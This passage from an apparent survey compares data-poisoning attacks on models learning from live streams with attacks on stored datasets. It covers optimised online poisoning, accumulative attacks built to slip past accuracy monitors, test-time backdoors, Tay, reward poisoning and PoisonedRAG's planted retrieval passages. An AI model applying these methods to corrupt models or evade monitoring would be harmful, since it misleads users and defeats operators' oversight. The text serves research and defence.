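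$$D\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. To measure the false-alarm rate reliably, they suggest holding new data for, say, 24 hours before the detector learns from it. In practice, this turns continual retraining back into scheduled retraining.

These limits apply to one simple detector. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural-network detectors that keep learning in industrial control systems, and reported in *Can’t Boil This Frog* that these detectors were robust to poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined another possible target in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*: the tools that detect when malware has changed since a classifier learned to recognise it.

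### What happened to Tay

The attacks on spam filters and network monitors were experiments. A real case that people often cite is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee apologised for the chatbot's offensive posts. He confirmed that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and accepted responsibility for not anticipating it. But PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked.

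At least some of the posts may have involved no learning. When a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted the user's words. A very simple program can do this without changing any parameters, so this kind of copying is inference-time manipulation. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft's explanation did not include this.

Tay's website did promise some kind of learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* (2016) quotes it as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so that the experience could become more personal. However, a chatbot can personalise its answers without retraining, by storing notes about each user and adding them to its input. Offensive replies that no user dictated wouldn't prove poisoning either, because they could have come from the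 data Microsoft used to build Tay.

Microsoft's statement is good evidence that users deliberately abused Tay, but it doesn't establish that they poisoned its training. Stronger evidence of poisoning would be offensive replies to new users who hadn't asked for them, on subjects Tay had handled normally before the attack. Comparing Tay's parameters and stored phrases before and after those 16 hours would show whether users had changed them.

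## Attacks computed while the stream runs: three laboratory studies

Kloft and Laskov could calculate the exact best attack on their traffic detector because the detector is little more than a single moving point. The best attack on a classifier that learns by gradient descent is harder to calculate, because the attacker has to work through every later update to find out what one poisoned sample will do. Wang and Chaudhuri did this in 2018 for linear classifiers. Later studies considered attackers who can't see upcoming data, and attacks on neural networks.

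### Choosing which points to change

The classifier in the 2018 study has a vector of weights $w$ and takes a small step after each example in a stream of length $T$. Write $f(w)$ for the harm that the weights $w$ cause, such as the error rate. An attacker with a *semi-online* goal maximises $f(w_T)$, the harm done by the final classifier. This suits a company that trains on a stream once and then uses the result. An attacker with a *fully-online* goal maximises the total over every classifier along the way,

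$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

which suits a tool that predicts share prices while it is still learning.

Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a change to one example carries through to every later classifier. By the chain rule, the effect of example $x_i$ on the final harm is a product with one factor for each update in between:

$$\frac{\partial f(w_T)}{\partial x_i}=g\,J_{T-1}\,J_{T-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\,D_i$$

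Here $D_i$ is the direct effect of $x_i$ on the next weights $w_{i+1}$, each $J_t$ describes how a small change in $w_t$ changes $w_{t+1}$, and $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at the final weights. If the data has $d$ features, each $J_t$ is a $d\times d$ matrix, and multiplying a vector by it takes about $d^2$ multiplications. An attacker who starts at the end of the stream and works backwards can reuse most of the product from one example to the next, so computing the gradients for all $T$ examples takes on the order of $Td^2$ steps. In the experiments, the stream had 400 examples and the handwritten digits had 50 features, so this takes about a million multiplications, which is trivial for a computer.

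Deciding which $K$ examples to change is much harder. There are about $2\times10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 examples out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts. Their Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient. The Interval attack searches for the best run of $K$ consecutive examples. Teach-and-Reinforce makes some of its changes at the start, to teach the classifier wrong answers, and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream.

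The best positions depended on the attacker's goal and on how the step size changed over time. The table shows where the Interval attack placed its poison.

| Step size | Semi-online goal | Fully-online goal |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start |
| Falls slowly, as $1/\sqrt t$ | End | Start |
| Falls fast, as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

After 100 examples, a slowly falling step size is a tenth of its original value, and a fast-falling one is a hundredth. When the step size falls fast, later examples hardly change the classifier, so the attacker has to act early. When it stays larger, later examples partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones, so the best time to damage the final classifier is just before the stream ends. An attacker who wants the most total harm prefers the start, because an early change affects more of the classifiers produced during the stream.

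All three attacks worked best when the learner's step size shrank quickly, and they damaged the final classifier more easily than the whole sequence of classifiers. The researchers suggest that both settings are vulnerable because the result depends heavily on a few examples. They recommend averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream, but didn't test this.

Except on a simple synthetic dataset, these attacks were highly effective and did more damage than label flips or poison from the 2012 SVM method placed at random positions. This shows that an attacker gains from knowing the order of the data. But both attackers poison the same stream, so the comparison doesn't show whether a stored dataset would be easier to poison.

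The attack in the 2018 study is not in real time, because the attacker knows the whole stream in advance. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) calls such an attacker *clairvoyant*. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2018 study as evidence that dynamic attackers can be more powerful than static ones, but the attacker in the 2018 study never has to react to anything.

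### Filters on a stream

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) gave the learner a filter. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier in which each example moves the weights along or against its own feature vector, depending on its label. To steer the classifier towards a chosen target, the attacker needs examples that move the weights in the right direction and also pass the filter.

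A filter that only limits the length of the feature vector always accepts some of these, because it accepts short vectors in every direction. An attacker who can insert examples anywhere then needs at most a roughly fixed number of extra examples each time they halve the remaining distance to the target. If the filter accepts nothing that helps, even in combination, the attacker can't reach the target with any amount of poison. Steinhardt's team also studied a filter that measures distance along the line joining the two class centres, and it could achieve this while accepting 70–80% of clean examples. It had a considerable advantage, because the researchers calculated its centres from clean data that the attacker couldn't touch.

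They also tested a more realistic attacker, who knows only the stream so far and can insert poison only at positions fixed in advance. The outcome depended on how quickly the classifier learned from clean data. Two invented tasks show the extremes, each with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. One clean example is enough for the classifier to learn the task, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them, while a poisoned example can push all 10,000 weights the wrong way at once. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

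Real datasets followed the same pattern. Poisoning 10% of the stream did the least damage on breast-cancer records, which have nine features, and the most on IMDB reviews, which have 100. With a weak filter, the attacker could cause more errors on the IMDB reviews than there were poisoned examples. The damage on pictures of digits and clothes fell in between, even though they have 784 features. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pictures' regular structure. Filters usually worked best when they accepted 70% or 90% of clean examples. Stricter filters discarded so much clean data that the classifier learned too slowly.

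### Attackers who have to guess the future

Zhang and colleagues studied how much an attacker loses by not knowing what data will come next. Their attacker sees the current model and the data so far. At each step, it simulates a possible continuation of the stream by drawing from past examples, and works out the best series of changes to make. It makes only the first change, then plans again when the next real example arrives.

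They prove that if the stream keeps drawing from the same finite dataset, the most an attacker can lose by estimating the data's distribution, rather than knowing it, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observed examples. In experiments, these attacks came close to the best possible, while a *greedy* attack, which optimises only the effect of the next update, performed poorly by comparison.

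Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, reached a very different conclusion about greedy attacks. They describe the problem with a teacher, a student and an attacker. The *teacher* is a function that gives every input its correct label, and stands for the environment. The *student* is the model that learns from these labels in batches. The *attacker* intercepts each batch and alters the labels so that the student learns a different function, the target. For each batch, the attacker picks a number $a$ and changes every label to

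$$y^\dagger=(1-a)\,y_{\text{teacher}}+a\,y_{\text{target}}$$

With $a=0$ the labels stay correct, and with $a=1$ they are the ones the attacker wants.

Larger changes cost more. Let $d$ be the student's distance from the teacher, with 0 for a student that matches the teacher and 1 for one that matches the target. If the batches are very large, a linear student simply learns the blended labels and ends up at $d=a$. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker's cost per update is then

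$$\tfrac12Ca^2+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

where the first term is the price of altering labels and the second measures how far the student still is from the target. The cost is lowest when $Ca=1-a$, so the student settles at

$$d=\frac{1}{C+1}$$

With $C=1$, that is halfway. If the target reverses every label, the student's output is then $1-2d$ times the teacher's. At $d=0.49$, the output is only 2% as large as the teacher's but has the same sign, so the student still classifies everything correctly, while at $d=0.51$ it gets everything wrong. Someone who monitors only accuracy would therefore see almost no change until it collapses. With smaller batches, the student's weights fluctuate and accuracy falls more gradually.

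For a greedy attacker and batches of $P$ samples, the average student settles at

$$d=\frac{1}{C\,\dfrac{P}{P+2}+1}$$

With $C=1$, this gives 0.75 for single samples, 0.55 for batches of ten, and close to 0.5 for very large batches. The attacker has to use one value of $a$ for the whole batch, so small batches help, and with a single sample the attacker can choose the value that suits that sample. An attacker who picks a separate value for every sample reaches 0.75 whatever the batch size, though this takes more computation.

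These results assume that the attacker can alter every label. If the attacker can reach only a share $\rho$ of each batch and doesn't compensate for the rest, the formula becomes

$$d=\frac{1}{C\,\dfrac{P}{\rho P+2}+1}$$

With $C=1$ and batches of ten, altering half the labels gives a distance of 0.41, and altering one in ten gives 0.23. For very large batches, the distances are 0.33 and 0.09. But $C$ is a weight in the attacker's calculation that doesn't correspond to a sum of money or a number of samples, so these distances don't show how hard it would be to attack a real system.

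Margiotta and colleagues then compared the greedy attacker with a clairvoyant one on the same stream. The greedy attacker usually made larger changes, but the student followed almost the same path, and the total that the attacker tries to minimize was only slightly higher. Calibration let the greedy attacker do nearly as well. It looks one update ahead but multiplies the harm after that update by a weight, which for the linear student is the number of inputs divided by the step size. In the experiments the weight was $10/0.2=50$, so the attacker valued the harm as if it would last for about 50 updates. This weighting might explain why Zhang and colleagues found greedy attacks so much weaker, but the two results aren't directly comparable because their attacker altered inputs as well as labels.

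The comparison with a clairvoyant attacker covers only linear regression and a simple one-layer network, because the calculation became unmanageable for two layers. The researchers also ran greedy attacks on real images, using logistic regression and three convolutional networks. Accuracy collapsed in every case once the penalty for altering labels was low enough. However, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the two largest networks, and the results for the third, LeNet, come from single runs.

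The attacker also needs extensive access. The greedy attacker knows the student's current weights and learning rule, sees each batch before the student does, and practises on past data while the student is still training on clean labels. A spammer lacks this access, though someone who had taken over a company's labelling service might have some of it. The student has no defences, and the study covers only the long run. According to the study, attacks on complex networks also slow learning, so a real attacker might run out of time.

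### Making the model fragile first

A greedy attack that lowers accuracy step by step gives a monitor time to stop the training. In 2021, Pang and colleagues designed an attack to avoid this gradual decline. Its preparatory phase, which they call *accumulative*, leaves accuracy nearly unchanged but makes the model fragile, so that a single later update causes most of the accuracy loss.

One training step on a batch $S$ changes the loss on clean validation data by approximately

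$$-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L(S_{\text{val}};\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(S;\theta)$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During the preparation, the attacker moves the parameters towards a place where the two gradients point in opposite directions for one chosen batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse, even if every image in it is clean.

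To reach that point, the attacker alters each earlier batch so that its gradient combines two directions. One is the direction of ordinary training, which keeps accuracy up. The other makes the product of the two gradients smaller and eventually negative. The attacker recalculates both directions after every update, so this is dynamic poisoning.

In the simulation of ordinary online learning, a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs and then on altered ones to prepare it for the attack. This preparation lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to about 81%. The table shows how many more percentage points it lost in the single update on the chosen batch. In the last column, the attacker also kept improving that batch during the preparation.

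| Largest change to a pixel in the chosen batch | No preparation | Preparation | Preparation and improved batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean batch) | gained 0.7 | 4.0 | not applicable |
| 3% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 6% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |

The largest loss in this set of experiments was 12.0 points, but to produce it the researchers also raised the momentum of the victim's training algorithm from 0.9 to 1.1. Momentum controls how strongly earlier updates carry over into later ones, and an attacker who controls only the data couldn't change it.

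The attack was weaker but still worked when fewer images were altered. Altering 10% of the images in a batch instead of all of them reduced the loss from 6.7 points to 2.2 with a fixed final batch, and from 12.0 points to 6.2 with an improved one.

The study's most striking result is a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% after one update. Pang and colleagues give this figure in their introduction, but they discuss the experiment under simulated federated learning, where the attacker alters the updates that participants send to the server. This attacker doesn't have to find images that produce the desired gradient or make them look normal to a person, so the result doesn't show that altered images could do the same damage.

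The main limit on this attacker is *gradient clipping*, which, much like norm bounding, shrinks any gradient longer than a set length. The table shows accuracy after the final update. In the middle column, the attacker skips the preparation and sends one greatly enlarged poisoned update.

| Limit on gradient length | Enlarged poisoned update | Preparation, then a clean update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
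| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without clipping, the preparation is unnecessary, because one huge update reduces the network to guessing among ten classes. A clipping limit of 10 blocks most of that damage but hardly affects the prepared attack, which is spread over 1,000 smaller steps. The strictest limit nearly stops the prepared attack too, although a more aggressive version of the attack still lowers accuracy to 76.6%. Strict clipping also slows ordinary learning.

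Several outlier detectors also rated the prepared samples as less unusual than those from ordinary stream poisoning. An operator who monitors only accuracy may get no clear warning before the final update.

The attacker needs full access to the model's current state and has to know the final batch from the beginning, because the preparation aims at it. Someone who can supply entire batches could arrange to know the final one. Computing the poison took 2.47 seconds per batch of 100 images, slightly longer than the 2.33 seconds an ordinary stream attack took. That is still too slow for a stream in which a new batch arrives every second, unless the attacker has faster hardware than the single graphics card in the experiments. The study measures the drop after one update and doesn't report how quickly the model would recover. Zhao and colleagues still list accumulative poisoning among techniques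 for future research, four years after this study demonstrated it.

### Learning new tasks and adapting during use

More recent work asks how much harm a dynamic attacker could do at worst. Bose and colleagues assume that each arriving sample has a fixed chance of being poison, and that the attacker sees everything that has happened so far. Let $h(\theta)$ be the harm a model does, $\theta'$ the model after the next update, and $V$ any function that gives each model a score. If

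$$h(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[V(\theta')]-V(\theta)\le B$$

for every possible model and every sample the attacker is allowed to send, then the average harm in the long run can't exceed $B$. Over many updates, the score added at one step cancels the score subtracted at the next, which leaves only the harm. The defender looks for the $V$ that gives the lowest $B$. The argument holds for any learning algorithm of this kind, but the researchers could compute useful bounds only for simple ones, namely estimating an average and training a linear classifier.

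In *continual learning*, a model learns tasks one after another. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who can reach the data for only one task and can't see the trained model, far less access than Margiotta's or Pang's attacker has. It argues that most standard filters are poorly suited to this setting because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. If most of one task's data is poisoned, the poison may look normal within that task.

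One possible defence compares each task with others. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses such a check and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. For example, an attacker might poison 100 of the first 10,000 tasks but only 1,000 of the first million, so that the poisoned share falls from 1% to 0.1%. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who poisons 1% of the tasks indefinitely.

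In *test-time adaptation*, a finished model keeps adjusting its parameters on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, for example to cope with a camera that has become blurred. A hostile input that changes those parameters is stream poisoning, even though it looks like inference-time manipulation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a few poisoned inputs substantially worsened such models. In one of those attacks, the attacker prepared the poison on a surrogate model, so full access to the victim's model isn't always necessary.

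*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that gives a clean model something like a backdoor while it is in use, without altering the original training data. The model then misclassifies inputs that carry the trigger but otherwise behaves much as before. This is consistent with NIST's observation that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, because the same inputs serve as both.

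## Why a live stream is harder to poison, and where it is not

An attacker on a live stream has to work quickly, without knowing what data will arrive next, against a model that keeps changing. Someone who poisons a stored dataset avoids most of these problems. Many published stream attacks avoid them too, because the researchers gave the attacker the model's parameters or the entire stream in advance.

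### Working against the clock

Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker that replanned after every example. They gave it up to 24 hours on a desktop processor to poison 300 examples, or nearly five minutes each. A filter that receives a message every second would learn from almost 300 more messages while the attacker planned one example. The attacked models were also very simple, with at most 30 features. On three of the ten datasets, the attacker could plan only 20 examples ahead instead of 80 within the 24 hours, and the attack did worse.

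An attacker can do much of this work beforehand. The researchers also spent 24 hours training a network to choose the poison, then used it for the whole attack without retraining it. On most datasets it did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the upcoming data, though it had 1,000 clean examples to train on.

Someone who poisons a stored dataset can work until the next training run, which may be weeks away. One attack on the Enron emails took 286 minutes to compute, which would hardly matter on that schedule. The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, check whether the poison works, and start again if it doesn't. A stream attacker can rehearse on a substitute too, but can't retry a failed attack on the same part of the real stream.

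### Data that hasn't arrived

In one small test, Zhang's attacker did almost as well without knowing future data as with it. The score combined how far the model stayed from the attacker's goal with how much the attacker changed the data, so lower was better for the attacker. It was 3,643 with no attack, 1,265 when the attacker had to guess future data, and 1,256 when the attacker knew it.

But the stream in that test always drew from the same distribution, so past data was a good guide, whereas real streams change. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained classifiers to sort news headlines by category. A classifier trained on the latest month recognised 59% of world-news headlines, while one trained on the latest twelve months recognised 26%. An attacker who used last year's headlines to predict next month's would probably have similar trouble.

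Theorists have studied how much an attacker gains from seeing the data. In the *malicious noise* model, points arrive one at a time, and the attacker knows only those that have already arrived. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) shows that this attacker is equivalent to one who only adds points, whether or not that attacker has seen the sample. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that seeing the sample makes no fundamental difference for any type of corruption, provided the learner can collect more data. The learner trains on a random part of the larger sample, so the attacker can't tell which points will be used. The learner may need much more data, because the sample has to grow polynomially. If it had to grow as the square, for example, 1,000 points would become a million.

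*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) considers an attacker who sees the whole sample and chooses which points to corrupt. It shows that if a learner ignores contradictory examples and tolerates malicious noise at one rate, it can be converted into a learner that tolerates this stronger attacker at any rate below half of that. For these learners, choosing from the whole sample therefore helps an attacker at most about as much as doubling the share of points they can corrupt. None of these results applies directly to a model that must update on each point in the order it arrives.

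### A model that keeps changing

A dynamic attacker also needs to know the model's current state. Bose and colleagues assume an attacker who can see everything, and defend this by pointing out that a real attacker can sometimes work out hidden parameters from a model's answers. But a model trained on a stream may change before the attacker has asked enough questions to do this.

An attacker who poisons stored data doesn't need the model's current parameters but still has to guess how the victim will train it. If the guess is wrong, the attack can fail. Bullseye Polytope, for example, rarely worked against a network the attacker didn't know.

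### Fewer chances to act

If an attacker controls 1% of a stream and the model updates on batches of 100, about 37% of the batches will contain no poison, so the attacker can't influence those updates. Poison that makes up 1% of a stored dataset also misses about 37% of the batches, but each poisoned sample returns in every epoch. Over 40 epochs it contributes to 40 updates, whereas the student in Margiotta and colleagues' experiments used each batch only once.

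This could help plant a backdoor if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the poison has to appear in a certain number of successive updates. But repeating one sample 40 times probably teaches a model less than 40 different samples would. The advantage also disappears if training makes only one pass over the data, as when Souly's team fine-tuned Llama.

### How quickly the poison fades

Later clean data can also undo the attacker's work. Bose and colleagues illustrate learning on a stream with a running estimate of an average, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the estimate $\theta$ starts at 0, honest data average 0, and each new point $z$ changes the estimate according to

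$$\theta_{t+1}=0.99\,\theta_t+0.01\,z_t$$

An attacker sends ten points in a row, each with value 10. The estimate rises to $10\times(1-0.99^{10})$, or about 0.96. Each clean point then shrinks the estimate by 1% on average, so after $n$ clean points it is about $0.96\times0.99^n$.

The same ten points in a stored dataset of 1,000 raise its mean by only $10\times10/1{,}000=0.1$, but this shift returns every time the operators retrain, until someone removes the points.

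| Clean points since the attack | Shift in the running estimate | Shift in the stored mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 225 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

The stream attack does more damage at first, but the stored attack does more after about 225 clean points. The stored attack takes longer to catch up in total error over time. The stream attack's shifts in the running estimate eventually add up to 100, and the stored attack's constant shift of 0.1 needs 1,000 points to reach the same total.

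The peak is high because this learner has a short memory. If each new point had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ten points would raise the estimate by only about 0.1, the same as in the stored dataset. The poison would also take about 690 clean points to lose half its effect, instead of 69. Slower learning therefore reduces the immediate damage but makes the effect last longer.

The effect of stored poison can also fade if the operators keep adding clean data. After another 1,000 clean points, the shift in the stored mean would be 0.05. If both systems receive clean points at the same rate, the stored attack's shift becomes larger than the stream attack's after about 247 points instead of 225.

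A stream attacker could keep the estimate at an average of 0.1 by poisoning one point in every hundred. That is the same 1% share as in the stored dataset, but the attacker has to send another ten poisoned points for every 1,000 that arrive, for as long as the attack lasts.

How long the damage lasts depends on how quickly data arrives. With one point a second, half the effect disappears in just over a minute, but with one point a day it takes more than two months. The effect of poisoning also fades less evenly in a neural network than in this estimate. Every clean point pulls the estimate back towards 0, whereas clean text without a backdoor's trigger weakens the backdoor only indirectly.

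### Going back to an earlier model

The operators of a live system can stop updates and restore a saved model. In the example, restoring the estimate from just before the attack removes the whole shift. The operators need to know roughly when the attack began, but not which points were poisoned, and they lose whatever the model has learned from honest data since then. When the poisoned points are in stored data, restoring an earlier model helps only until the next training run that uses them.

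If an attacker starts slowly, operators will find it hard to tell how far back to roll the model. They may not have kept a version from before the attack, or may restore one that is already slightly poisoned.

Wang and Feizi propose judging robustness by time instead of the number of poisoned samples. They call the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection the attack's *earliness*, and the time from the first poisoned sample to the last its *duration*. If collection ends in December and poisoned samples arrive only in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two months. The attacker can add or remove any number of samples but can't backdate them.

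Their defence trains a separate classifier on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24. Suppose 18 vote for the correct category and six for another. An attack that began within the last five months can corrupt only the five newest classifiers, however many samples it adds. Even if all five switch to the other category, the correct one still wins 13 to 11. An attack that began seven months ago could corrupt seven classifiers, which is enough to reverse the result.

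The protection is weaker when each classifier trains on more than one month of data. If each trains on $n$ months, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ classifiers. If each classifier used a year of data, a single poisoned month could corrupt 12 of the 24 votes.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published from 2012 to 2017. They simulated monthly retraining and used the last 35 months for testing. By combining the votes of 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data, they could prove that a sizable share of the headlines would be classified correctly under any attack that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6–9 months. An attacker who started two years earlier could corrupt all 24 votes. Even without poison, a single classifier trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time.

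The defence also depends on reliable dates. News publishers know when they published their own articles, but someone who buys an expired domain can put a new image at an old address. A defender who dated the image by when the address first appeared in a dataset would place the poison years too early. Using the date of the first download would avoid this.

The running estimate is more vulnerable to recent attacks, and the voting system to old ones. Ten poisoned points that arrive just before someone uses the running estimate can shift it by 0.96, while a newly poisoned month changes at most one vote in 24. An old attack soon stops affecting the running estimate, but the voting system may still count votes from classifiers that an attack corrupted a year ago. Bose and colleagues note, however, that Wang and Feizi's attacker doesn't react to the learner, so the voting system isn't designed to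 defend against dynamic poisoning.

### Where the stream attacker does better

Seeing the current model can help an attacker a great deal when a sample's effect depends on what the model has already learned. It doesn't help an attacker who wants to push the running estimate upward, because a poisoned point adds the same amount whatever the estimate is.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. The attacker changes the rewards so that the program learns bad actions in certain situations. An attacker who watches the program's progress can temporarily reward actions that lead it to those situations, while one who ignores its progress has to wait for it to reach them by chance. The researchers' bound on the time needed grows polynomially with the number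 of possible situations for the attacker who watches, but exponentially for the one who doesn't. The faster attack has to change rewards by larger amounts, and the polynomial bound holds only if the attacker targets few situations.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares the same two kinds of attacker in a task where a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. It measures *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. In one setting, a model trained to resist only non-adaptive attacks had a regret of 14.1 against them and 44.6 against adaptive ones. A model trained to resist adaptive attacks had regrets of 19.6 and 21.5, so this training removed most of the difference. The model learns from the record of past choices in its input without changing its parameters, so this is, strictly speaking, inference-time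 manipulation, but it still shows that reacting helps the attacker.

Small batches can also help attackers other than Margiotta's greedy one. In the running estimate, if the operators averaged the points in groups of ten before each update and gave each average a weight of 0.01, the ten poisoned points would shift the estimate by about 0.1 instead of 0.96. Operators who use larger batches often increase the step size too, which would reduce this protection.

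Stopping an attack or restoring an earlier model may also come too late, as with the sudden collapse that Pang and colleagues engineered. If a company trades shares using a poisoned price forecast, restoring the earlier model won't reverse the trades.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare stored-data and stream poisoning with the same budget and knowledge. The 2020 study of rewards says in passing that poisoning stored data is "relatively easier" because the attacker has all of it at once. The 2019 study of attackers who guess future data, which has the same lead author, calls stream poisoning "a potentially more severe threat" because the attacker can adapt. Both remarks could be true, since the easier attack need not do more damage, but neither study tests the comparison.

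The 2018 experiments by Wang and Chaudhuri don't settle the question either. Margiotta and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the whole stream effectively faces an offline problem. Bose and colleagues poisoned 1–5% of the data in their image tests and compared three attacks with a calculated worst case, but they didn't include a poisoned stored dataset.

Souly's fine-tuning experiments come closer because they compared shuffled poisoned data with poisoned data placed all at the beginning or all at the end, but didn't include a dynamic attacker.

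A fair test would use the same model, clean data and number of poisoned samples for both attacks. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an equal budget, because ten stored samples appear a total of 400 times over 40 epochs. Giving both attackers equal knowledge is also hard, because a stored-data attacker can't see the parameters of a model that doesn't exist yet, though someone with the training code, the data and the random seed could reproduce them. Researchers would need to keep measuring after the attack ends, since the ranking of the running estimate and the stored mean reverses after 225 clean points.

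### Poison that the model only looks up

An attacker can avoid training by planting false documents where a system searches for answers, such as the web pages a chatbot looks up or a company's own records. Searching for documents to answer from is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A false passage can affect an answer as soon as the search can find it, while a passage in a training set has no effect until the next training run.

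PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou, Geng and colleagues, inserts passages that closely match a chosen question and support a chosen wrong answer. The team reported a success rate of about 90% with five such passages per question in a collection of millions. The collection's size offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search ranks highest. As with a rare backdoor trigger, the false passages compete only with clean ones on the same subject.

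The effect is narrow and easy to reverse once someone finds the cause. Questions that don't retrieve the false passages get their usual answers, and deleting the passages ends the attack without retraining. Clean passages can also end it by ranking higher in the search. But the poison doesn't fade on its own, so a false passage in a company's internal records could keep causing wrong answers for years if nobody checks the records. If the company later trains a model on those records, or on answers based on them, the passage becomes stored-data poison, and deleting it from the search collection will no longer be enough to end the attack.
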